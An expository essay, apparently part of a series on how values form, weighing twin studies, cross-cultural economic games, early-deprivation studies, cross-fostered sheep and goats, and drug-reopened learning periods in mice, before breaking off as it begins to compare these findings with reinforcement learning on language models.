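In 2022 Geoffrey Miller used the twin findings to argue that shard theory is too close to a "blank slate" view of the mind. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable, and growing up in the same household explains little of the variation in them. Miller reasoned that if everyone had much the same few crude rewards and learned their values from experience, differences in values would come mostly from family and culture. He added that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex, not only in the older parts of the brain.

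Pope and Turner replied that their theory doesn't require everyone to have the same reward system. It is mainly about how genes can influence values, and it predicts no particular level of heritability. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is very unlikely to have selected for skill at algebra. Genes might affect this ability by changing how quickly certain areas of the cortex learn or how their neurons first connect, and they could influence values in the same indirect way.

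Byrnes finds twin studies convincing, and he thinks people inherit rewards to learn from rather than a gene for each thing they like. He guesses that the whole innate reward function would take thousands of lines of code, while a list of everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

This account can also explain why some traits become more heritable with age, which Miller regards as evidence against shard theory. Byrnes imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. She never hears any as a child, but as an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to come across these ideas and adopt them. Her genes then influence her politics more than they did in childhood.

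Miller also disputes Turner's inaccessibility argument. Evolution produced hearts and spines even though nobody can say how genes encode them, so he sees no reason why it couldn't produce a fear of death. Turner accepts that evolution favoured people who avoid deadly things, but says his claim is only about circuits that would have to detect the learned concept of death. Evolution's success in building organs doesn't answer this claim, since a heart doesn't have to detect anything learned.

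The twin evidence therefore rules out the theory that everyone starts with the same rewards and the same way of learning, but Pope, Turner and Byrnes don't hold that theory. We can't tell from the twin evidence whether genes influence values mainly through reward, learning or something else, such as how other people react to a person's looks.

It also reveals very little about culture. Nearly all the twins in a typical study grow up in the same country, so whatever they all learn there can't explain why some of them differ from others. If every family in a country taught its children to worship the same god, a twin study there would find no effect from this teaching.

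## How far values vary between cultures

A comparison between countries can detect the effects of teaching that people within a country share, which a twin study misses. It also reverses the test with wolves and voles, because people everywhere have broadly similar innate systems but grow up with different experiences. If values differ greatly between countries, most of the difference must come from experience.

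Values can differ in several ways. People in one culture might pursue something, such as ritual purity, that people elsewhere don't care about. Parents in two cultures might want their children to be both obedient and independent but disagree about which matters more. Or people might agree that they should share food but disagree about whether they owe a stranger any. The last difference is easy to overlook because both sides would describe their values in the same words.

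### Dividing money in 15 societies

Economists study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers part of a sum of money to a second player, the responder, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. University students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

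*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports how people played the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60 per cent, with the highest in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. The table gives some of the other results.

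| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

People often behaved in the game much as they do in daily life. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and give up their own share. The Hadza also share meat, but largely because they fear gossip and exclusion, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. In the game, the Hadza made low offers and refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au sometimes refused offers of more than half. In their society, accepting a large gift lowers a person's status and puts them in the giver's debt.

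Genetic differences probably don't explain these results. The Quichua and their neighbours the Achuar often intermarry, but the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average. The Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in smaller camps 27 per cent, although people move freely between camps.

Sex, age, wealth and education didn't consistently predict how people played. Two features of a society together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies: how much people depended on cooperation outside the family, and how involved they were in markets and larger communities. However, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on these features partly by discussion among themselves, and they can't tell whether markets make people fairer or fair-minded people build markets.

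The procedure also varied from place to place. One researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to sharing meat, and players in Lamalera divided packets of cigarettes instead of money. Some groups included only ten pairs. But these differences can't easily explain the whole range of offers. One researcher used the same procedure in three places and got average offers of 26 per cent from the Machiguenga, 34 per cent from the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent from students in Los Angeles.

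A more serious problem is that offers don't directly measure values. The average Hadza offer was close to the one that would have earned the proposer the most money, given how often responders refused, so a Hadza proposer might have wanted to keep everything but feared refusal. Fear of refusal can't be the only reason for sharing, though, because in the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse, the Hadza still gave away 20 per cent on average, the Orma of Kenya 31 per cent and the Tsimane 32 per cent.

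Players in different societies may also have understood the game differently. In another game, each player could contribute to a common fund, which the researchers increased and divided equally among the players. The Orma called it the "harambee game", after the collections they hold to build a school or a road. Richer households are expected to give more to a real harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference to what the Orma offered in the ultimatum game. The Orma seem to have treated the common fund as a harambee and followed the custom for one, so some of the variation between societies may reflect local customs rather than how much people care about fairness.

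### Intentions, unequal shares and survey answers

In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to judge someone who had caused harm, either deliberately or by accident. People in every society gave some weight to intention, but the amount varied widely, and so did the kinds of wrongdoing for which it mattered. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some situations. Cultures may differ mainly in how many situations they treat this way.

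Such a difference doesn't always come from different ideas about blame. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe that disaster will follow even if the couple don't know they are related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that these people still understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. They think about blame, but they are more troubled by the separate question of what incest means for society.

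Studies of children offer evidence about when such differences appear. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven countries. One child in each pair could accept or refuse a division of sweets, and if that child refused, neither got any. In all seven countries, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also refuse divisions that gave them more. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) puts the usual age at about 4 for the first kind of refusal and about 8 for the second.

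Both reactions could be learned, since children everywhere have siblings or playmates who take more than their share and could all learn to resent it. The kind of reward may also matter. *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* reports that it affects how adults respond in a task designed for children. A sweet may be worth more to a child who rarely gets one, so that child gives up more by refusing it.

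Surveys cover far more people and can also track change. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers to 40 questions from the World Values Survey, given by 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread of these averages increased by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as important fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

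Forty years is far too short for genetic change to explain this, so it is some of the clearest evidence that experience affects what people say they value. However, the spread grew by an average of only about 0.004 per survey round, and the growth slowed over time. Countries can also move apart while changing in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

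Jackson and Medvedev caution that different questions might change the result and that the samples may miss some groups, such as indigenous people. People may also tell an interviewer what they think is acceptable to say, which can change faster than what they would make sacrifices for.

### What cultures have in common

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about these behaviours. All the judgements they found were positive. Most of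 the seven behaviours appeared in most societies, and equally often in every region.

In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to another 196 societies, using software that counts words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions. But counting words is a cruder way to detect approval than having people read the texts, because a text can mention bravery without praising it.

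These categories are broad enough to hide large disagreements. "Helping your group" doesn't specify who belongs to the group. Revenge counts as a form of reciprocity, yet societies differ on whether it is right. In an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, revenge by a victim's relatives was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in only 38. The theory also allows for people condemning a cooperative act that interferes with a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This is reasonable, but it makes counterexamples harder to find.

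There is better evidence of agreement on specific cases. Curry and colleagues also cite a survey in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how much punishment various offences deserved.

Even if every culture shared a value, that wouldn't prove the value is innate. Every society has to raise children, divide food and stop fights from spreading, and different societies could arrive at similar rules by trial and error. The theory that Curry and colleagues tested includes cultural solutions to such problems as well as biological ones.

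Surveys also show a good deal of agreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and they reject strong claims that culture determines values. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others covered representative samples from 19 European countries and 62 countries worldwide.

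Researchers often describe such results by the share of variation that lies between countries:

share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Suppose people rate how important tradition is to them. If the standard deviation is 0.5 between countries' averages and 1.5 between people in the same country, differences between countries account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or 10 per cent, of the total variance. In the ultimatum game, differences between groups accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers.

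A small share means that we can't predict much about one person's values from their country. Experience may still matter a lot, because people in the same country have different parents, friends, schools and religions. Some measurement errors, such as careless answers, lower the share. If careless answers caused half the variance within countries in this example, the share among people's real ratings would be about 18 per cent. Other errors raise it, such as a translation that makes a question sound harsher in one language.

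Cultures differ considerably in how people rank values and whom they think those values protect. There is much less evidence that people in some cultures see no value in things that people elsewhere care about, such as loyalty or fairness.

### A drive to win approval

Comparing cultures shows how values vary with experience while the innate reward stays the same. It can't show what would happen with a different reward function, so this variation doesn't establish that experience matters more than innate reward. An innate reward might itself make people adopt the values of those around them.

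Byrnes proposed such a reward in 2025 and called it Approval Reward. In his theory, people innately feel good when a friend or someone they admire feels positively about them, and bad when that person feels negatively about them. The reaction is strongest when the other person seems important, and it weakens or reverses if that person is an enemy.

Suppose Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. When Carol wears baggy jeans, she finds Doris's pleasure rewarding. Later, even when alone, Carol gets a fainter reward from imagining what Doris would think. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and thinks this is part of what we call pride. If Doris had valued honesty or skateboarding, Carol would have come to value that instead.

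Approval also explains why people are selective about whom they copy. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, or deliberately break their rules. Many 13-year-olds hear far more from their parents and teachers than from older teenagers, so the amount of exposure alone can't explain whom they copy.

It is harder to explain why people punish those who break a norm. Byrnes suggests that Carol might mock someone's skinny jeans to show Doris whose side she is on. A reader objected that this wins approval only if people already treat mockery as a sign of support for the norm, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry over ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different things for dinner. Onlookers learn that anger reveals what someone cares about, and people can then show anger to signal what they care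 about.

A simple formula shows how such a drive could produce variation:

desire to do something = direct innate reward + *a* × local approval

Here *a* is the strength of the approval drive. Suppose giving food to a stranger has a direct reward of −1 because the giver goes hungry. Giving earns approval of +2 in one culture and −1 in another. If *a* is 1, the desire to give is +1 in the first culture and −2 in the second, a difference of 3. If *a* is 0.1, the values are −0.8 and −1.1, a difference of 0.3. The numbers are invented and real motives don't simply add up, but the example shows that a stronger innate drive can make cultures differ more. The reward system can therefore have a great deal of influence even when cultures differ widely.

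Byrnes uses a related rule of thumb. He thinks the desire for status is innate because it exists in all cultures and is stronger in some people than others, while a habit that varies mainly between cultures is more likely to be a learned norm. The evidence for the approval drive is still indirect. Byrnes expects to find the relevant neurons in the hypothalamus, but to his knowledge nobody has identified them. The theory also needs independent tests because he uses the same drive to explain things as varied as kindness, lying, fashion and self-image.

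### Evolved cultural learning

Henrich and colleagues give a different explanation. As early humans spread into environments as different as swamps and Arctic tundra, groups developed different institutions. Because the society a child would be born into was unpredictable, natural selection favoured children who could learn the preferences that suited it. Henrich and colleagues call human preferences "programmable" in this sense. Once a child has absorbed a norm such as treating strangers fairly, following it becomes a goal in itself.

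They support this with experiments in which children watched someone behave generously or selfishly and then copied that behaviour without any incentive. In some studies the effect lasted for months or extended to quite different situations, and children also judged and punished others by the standards they had learned. In economic games in the United States, children of about seven are rather selfish. They become fairer until about age 20 and change little after that.

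Unlike Byrnes's theory, this one doesn't require a reward each time a child adopts a norm. A tendency to copy certain people could have evolved as part of how children learn. But the two theories overlap. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and helped norms spread. Approval could therefore be one way cultural learning happens.

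Researchers also disagree about how much of this ability is innate. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed "norm system" that lets people learn local rules, follow them and punish those who break them, and discusses whether the motivation to do so is basic or comes from other motives. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural evolutionary explanation instead. If she is right, people acquire both the norms and part of the ability to learn them from experience.

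### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations remain. People may absorb whatever they see most often, they may adopt what wins them approval, or they may have an evolved tendency to copy certain people whether or not anyone approves. Under all three, children would usually grow up with the values of those around them.

*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. Someone who had absorbed only the rule "stealing is wrong" would have no reason to make these exceptions. The result suggests that people pay attention to what matters to those around them, as both Byrnes and Henrich would expect, although people could also learn the exceptions along with the rule.

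To separate exposure from approval, researchers need cases where the two conflict. For example, a child might spend most of the day with adults who value obedience but admire a group of older children who value daring. The child should come to value obedience if exposure matters most, and daring if approval matters most, particularly if the older children show that they like it. Everyday observation isn't enough to tell, because a child who already likes daring may seek out daring friends. An experiment would have to assign children's companions at random. Migrant families might provide a natural experiment, provided researchers account for the children's ages when they moved.

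Testing whether people copy when nobody can approve is harder. Adam Smith noted that someone who wanted only praise would need only to appear virtuous. In the dictator game, some players gave money away even though the other player didn't know who they were, which seems to support the view that people follow norms for their own sake. But the researchers knew what each player had done, and Byrnes would add that the players could imagine a friend's approval. If imagined approval counts, behaviour in private can't refute his theory. Researchers would have to find the circuit and test whether it activates when someone follows a norm alone.

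The formula suggests a more practical test. If approval produces most of the variation between cultures, people with a weak approval drive should resemble one another across cultures more than other people do. Byrnes thinks one kind of psychopathy involves a weak approval drive, so researchers could compare the choices of people with and without psychopathic traits in two countries with very different norms. If the gap between countries is the same for both groups, approval probably isn't the main way they acquired their values. If the gap is much smaller among people with psychopathic traits, that would support Byrnes, as long as both groups know the local norms equally well. The lack of clear racial bias in children with Williams syndrome offers slight support too, though social fear may explain it better than approval does.

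## When values become fixed

When a family emigrates, the children often take on far more of the new country's ways than their parents do. Perhaps the children's values were still forming when they moved, while their parents' had already settled. If early experience fixes values, a small early influence could outweigh a much larger later one. If rewards can still change values late in life, a large amount of earlier learning protects those values less.

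### Why older people might change less

*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* defines a sensitive period as a limited stage of development in which experience has unusually strong and lasting effects. A critical period is a stricter case, in which missing input causes the permanent loss of a function.

But people can also become harder to change just because they have more experience. Suppose someone's attitude to a custom is the average of all their years so far, where a year among people who approve counts as +1 and a year among people who disapprove counts as −1. A year of disapproval lowers the average from 1 to 0 if it follows one year of approval, but only to 0.82 if it follows ten. The attitude becomes more stable even though every year counts equally.

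The reward system may also change with age. At puberty, sex hormones make some people attractive who weren't before. A teenager who suddenly cares what a classmate thinks may learn no faster than a ten-year-old, but now gets a different reward from the same smile.

To distinguish a sensitive period from accumulation, researchers would compare people who had the same experiences in the opposite order. Suppose one person spends ten years among people who approve of a custom and then ten among people who disapprove, while another does the reverse. The table shows their final attitudes under three invented rules.

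| Rule | Approval first | Disapproval first |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0 | 0 |
| The first ten years count three times as much | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each year moves the attitude a tenth of the way towards +1 or −1 | −0.42 | +0.42 |

The bottom rule, the usual one for a learned value function, gives later experience more weight than earlier experience. What a system learns first therefore has no lasting advantage if the system keeps learning at a constant rate.

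### Children from Romanian institutions

Some of the best evidence on early timing in humans comes from children who lived in Romanian institutions, where each caregiver looked after many children. These studies measured attachment, social behaviour, intelligence and mental health, but not moral values.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, nearly all of whom had lived in institutions since soon after birth. The researchers recruited foster families and drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which 68 children would go to foster care. The other 68 received the usual care, which at first mostly meant staying in an institution.

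*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines the project's results up to ages 16 to 18. The children assigned to foster care scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child is withdrawn and rarely seeks comfort, and 0.35 lower on signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder, in which a child is too familiar with strangers. Their IQs were 0.39 standard deviations higher. Most of these benefits were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, although the effect on reactive attachment disorder shrank.

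By age 18, all but 13 of the children in the other group had also spent time in a family. The lasting gap is therefore partly between children who joined a family early and those who joined one later, as we would expect if there were a sensitive period. But the foster children also had more years of family life, and the researchers suggest that their early foster care may have led to further good experiences.

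Comparing children by age at placement gives a closer look at timing, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign age at random. *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues, 2010) found that children placed before 24 months were more likely to be securely attached at 42 months. On a combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, the benefit of early placement faded over time. The standardised effect of age at placement was −0.23 at 42 months, −0.18 at age 8 and −0.09 at age 16, by which time it was no longer statistically significant. But every foster child had joined a family by 33 months, so this comparison can't show what happens to a child who waits until six or seven.

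Later events became more important as the children grew up. Staying with the original foster family made little difference in early childhood, but in adolescence those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the same combined measure. *Signs of reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder* (Humphreys, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) assessed 111 of the children at age 12 and found no effect of age at placement on signs of either disorder. The share of their lives spent in institutions and the number of times they had changed caregivers did predict these signs, so the amount of bad care appears to matter more than its timing for these outcomes.

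At 16, the adolescents made up stories from lists of words, such as one about a child who has to tell a parent about a maths test that went badly. Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, scored the stories on how far the characters noticed each other's distress and helped. Adolescents who had lived in institutions averaged 3.69 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for those who never had. Foster care made no clear difference. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted the scores, but care quality at 30, 42 and 54 months did not.

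Better measurement at later ages could explain part of the apparent advantage of later care, which looks like the opposite of a sensitive period. At 30 and 42 months, the researchers rated care from a 90-minute video of the child with a caregiver. From 54 months on, two staff members who knew the families rated it from many hours of contact. The association between care and the stories was close to zero under the first method. It rose at 54 months, when the second method began, but was still too weak to be significant at that age.

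The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by families in England after the regime fell in 1989, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports a sharp threshold at six months in an institution. Children who had spent less time there did about as well as the UK adoptees, and nearly all the extra risk of later difficulties was among those who had stayed longer. Of the 101 children who had stayed longer, 26 had marked autistic features in childhood.

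The researchers were still in touch with 164 of the 217 participants at ages 22 to 25, and *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* found no sign that particular kinds of people were more likely to drop out. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, adults from the longer-stay group still had more autistic-type symptoms, attention problems, emotional difficulties and overfamiliarity with strangers, but no lasting cognitive impairment. They had spent at most 43 months in institutions, and the next twenty years or so in relatively advantaged homes did not remove these problems.

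The results would look the same whether a sensitive period begins at around six months or children of any age can withstand six months of deprivation but not more. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the children had entered institutions at an average age of about ten days, so the age at which a child left was almost the same as the time the child had spent there. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a group that entered institutions at, say, two years old and left at three. The children who left before six months had spent their earliest weeks in an institution without apparent lasting harm, which rules out the possibility that deprivation in those weeks is enough to cause it.

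Not all the difficulties were permanent. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that adoptees who received psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood tended to improve more, even after accounting for how long their deprivation had lasted. This help was not randomly assigned, so the families who obtained it may have differed in other ways.

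Both Romanian studies also have a limit that better timing data wouldn't remove. The children in institutions lacked care that every infant needs, which may have disrupted their brain development. Their situation differs from that of a child who learns one set of values and later meets another. The best evidence on the competing effects of two kinds of normal upbringing comes from farm animals.

### Sheep and goats with foster mothers

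In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998) gave newborn lambs to goats to raise, and newborn kids to sheep. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The animals grew up in mixed groups, so they also saw plenty of their own species.

*Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) gives the fuller results. The fostered animals played and groomed like their foster species, but they climbed, fed, fought and called like their own. As adults, the males strongly preferred to spend time and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and three years in flocks of their own species barely changed these preferences. Females also preferred the foster species at first, but less strongly. After one to two years in flocks of their own species, they would mate only with their own species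 but kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

In males, three years of company did not undo the effect of an early bond, which is some of the clearest evidence that the order of experiences can matter more than their amount. The females had the same kind of upbringing but did change, so early exposure doesn't always fix a preference. The researchers attribute the sex difference to hormones acting on the brain before or soon after birth.

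This experiment also separates early learning from a later reward. The researchers castrated some males within two days of birth, so these animals never went through a normal puberty. When given a short course of testosterone as adults, they showed the same mating preference as the other males. The hormone made mating attractive, but their foster mothers had already determined which partners they preferred. A new reward at puberty can therefore bring out an early preference without erasing it.

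An earlier experiment had a different outcome. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth and fed them milk replacer. Fifteen lambs each shared a pen with a kid, and the rest of the animals lived with their own species. At about eight months, each animal could stand near a group of rams or a group of male goats. Lambs from the mixed pairs chose goats about as much as ordinary goats did, and kids from the mixed pairs behaved like ordinary sheep. After 34 to 90 days with only their own species, the lambs and kids from the mixed pairs had reversed their preferences.

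Both results can be right. Price and Tomlinson offered their animals only male company, so they tested a social preference, whereas Kendrick and colleagues also tested mating. Price and Tomlinson's animals had also grown up with a companion of the same age and no mother. A male's bond with his mother may fix his sexual preferences in a way that ordinary companionship doesn't, much as a chick's early imprinting gives one individual a special status. So there may be no single age at which an animal's preferences become fixed, even within one sex of one species.

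### Sexual aversion between people who grow up together

The lack of attraction between people who grew up together, which the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck described in 1891, may also depend on timing.

In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked people about their siblings and how disgusting they would find sex with them. They identified two cues that another child is a sibling, which were seeing your mother care for the child as a newborn and the number of years you lived together. The first cue is strong evidence, but only the older child can have it. Among people without it, more years together went with stronger aversion, while among people with it, the years made little further difference. The same patterns appeared in how much the participants helped their siblings. Seeing your mother care for a newborn therefore seems to have an effect that otherwise takes years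 of living together, so even for a single aversion, how much the amount of experience matters depends on which cue a person has.

These results come from questionnaires, and later findings are not always consistent with them. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years of living with a sibling of the same sex affected participants' disgust and moral judgements about incest, but that years with a sibling of the other sex did not show the same pattern. If the aversion exists to prevent inbreeding, we would expect the reverse. The researchers consider their data too limited to explain why.

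The evidence for a particular sensitive period in incest avoidance is weaker than its fame suggests. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up in shared peer groups and rarely married one another. One influential analysis concluded that the first six years of life matter most for this avoidance. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that this conclusion depended on 14 marriages within peer groups. In eight of them, the couple had joined the same group after the age of six, but in 12 they had done so after the age of three, so the same marriages could equally support a sensitive period that ends at three.

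Research in Taiwan examined "minor marriages", in which a family adopted a girl and raised her to marry their son. Couples tended to have more children if the girl was older when she arrived, which led the researcher to favour a sensitive period in the first three years of life. But the number of children is an indirect measure of attraction, and a girl who arrived later had also spent fewer years with her future husband, so the effects of the timing and amount of contact are again hard to separate.

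### Early and late brain injury

Brain injuries show whether people need the same brain area to acquire values as to act on them. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps with decisions, emotion and empathy. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* reports that adults who damage this area typically score normally on tests of language, memory and intelligence, but become self-centred, show little empathy and make poor decisions.

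In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like patients injured as adults, they behaved badly despite normal intelligence. They also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems, whereas patients injured as adults usually still know the rules. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a somewhat larger group of patients with early injuries, though still fewer than a dozen. These patients were more willing than others to endorse breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such actions about as often as healthy people did.

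The obvious explanation is that a child needs this area to learn moral rules, while an adult has already learned them and stores much of that knowledge elsewhere. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. With so few patients, though, differences in the size and exact location of the injuries could explain much of this pattern. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* also suggests that the effects of an early injury become fully visible only once the brain has matured and the person faces greater social demands.

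These cases support a sensitive period for moral knowledge better than one for values. A patient injured at 40 can still say that lying to a friend is wrong but may no longer act as if it matters. Forty years of normal experience haven't protected that concern from later damage. Damage isn't the same as new experience or reward, so these cases don't show how easily an intact adult's concerns would change.

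### Migration, politics and settled attitudes

In 2011 Benjamin Cheung, Maciej Chudek and Steven Heine surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who had lived in Canada longer identified more with Canadian culture, but only if they had arrived when they were relatively young. This suggests that the effect of living in a new culture depends on a person's age.

However, children and adults experience a year in Canada differently. A child goes to a Canadian school and makes Canadian friends, while an adult may work and socialise mainly with other people from Hong Kong. The study also measured how strongly migrants identified with a culture, not whether they had adopted its values. Their identification with Chinese culture didn't decline with time in Canada, whatever their age on arrival, so the younger migrants seem to have added a Canadian identity without losing their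 Chinese one.

Political attitudes point to a much later sensitive period than attachment does. Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach (2023) modelled how generations of Americans have voted for president since the middle of the twentieth century. In their model, each voter keeps a running tally:

party preference = Σ *w*(age) × (how well a president seemed to be doing when the voter was that age)

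The estimate of *w* from the voting data peaks at around age 18, so this is not pure accumulation, which would require *w* to be the same at every age. Someone who turned 18 under a popular Republican president should therefore lean Republican decades later, even after living under several popular Democrats.

The model explains the voting of white Americans better than that of other groups, and it describes whole generations, not individuals. Its peak may occur simply because most people start to follow politics at about that age. If so, a person's first impressions of politics would be the ones that matter, at whatever age they form. Even with a very flexible brain, a two-year-old can't form a lasting view of presidents. First impressions may matter in the same way for other values.

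Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined how often adults change their minds for good. They used answers to 183 questions from a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times over four years. If people's views change for good, their second answer should predict their third much better than their first does. If their answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third about equally well. For example, someone whose settled answer is 4 on a five-point scale might say 2 one year because of a bad mood, but would probably return to 4.

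The results were mixed but closer to the settled pattern. Most changes didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour and on prominent issues. This fits early formation, but four years is too short to reveal slow change. Most adults also keep the same friends, work and town for four years, so their attitudes may be stable because nothing around them is pushing them to change. This stability therefore doesn't show that a strong new reward would fail to change them. The gambling of some patients on dopamine agonists shows that a change in reward can alter an adult's behaviour considerably, even if their values remain much the same.

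### Reopening a period of social learning in mice

If a sensitive period ends because of a change in the brain, it might be possible to reverse that change. Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tried this in mice. In the lab's test, a mouse spends a day with companions on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another, then chooses between the two. Adolescent mice tend to prefer the bedding they associate with company, and adults mostly don't.

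In 2019 Romain Nardou and colleagues in that laboratory reported that a dose of MDMA (ecstasy) restored the preference in adult mice. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* describes their proposed mechanism, in which MDMA releases oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens and makes cells there more responsive to it, restoring a way of weakening connections that is strongest in adolescence. The preference returned only if the mice were with other mice when they received the drug.

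A 2023 follow-up by the same group, *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, extended the result to other drugs. Adult male mice received one dose of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, at 96 days old. Two days later they showed the preference, while mice given salt water did not. LSD also worked. Eisenkoeck (2023), in *Psychedelics reopening windows of development in mice*, adds that ketamine worked but cocaine didn't, and that the effect lasted longer with drugs that act longer in people. The cocaine result suggests that feeling rewarding is not enough for a drug to have this effect.

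Even if other laboratories replicate the results, there are reasons for caution. The researchers defined when the period is "open" or "closed" by fitting a curve to the preferences of mice of different ages. Age explained only about 11 per cent of the variation between mice, so the boundary is far from sharp. As with dopamine agonists, the drug could also have changed either learning or reward. An adult mouse might again learn from company as an adolescent does, or it might just enjoy company more, in which case the sensitive period hasn't reopened.

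Some researchers hope to use the effect in people. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* proposes that a drug could put the brain into an open state while therapy brings back old memories, such as those of a trauma, so that patients can revise them safely. The mouse experiments offer limited support for this, because the mice acquired a new preference without having to give up an old one. A closer test would be to give one of these drugs to adult male sheep that were raised by goats, keep them with other sheep, and see whether they still prefer goats.

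## What carries over to language models

A language model already has tendencies from pretraining when developers begin reinforcement learning (RL), much as a male sheep raised by a goat already has firm preferences when researchers put him among other sheep. A newborn child has hardly any values for a reward to overturn, so the human case may exaggerate how much a reward can change a pretrained model. Children and language models also differ in other ways, not all of which suggest that the human case exaggerates the effect.

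### How training a model differs from growing up

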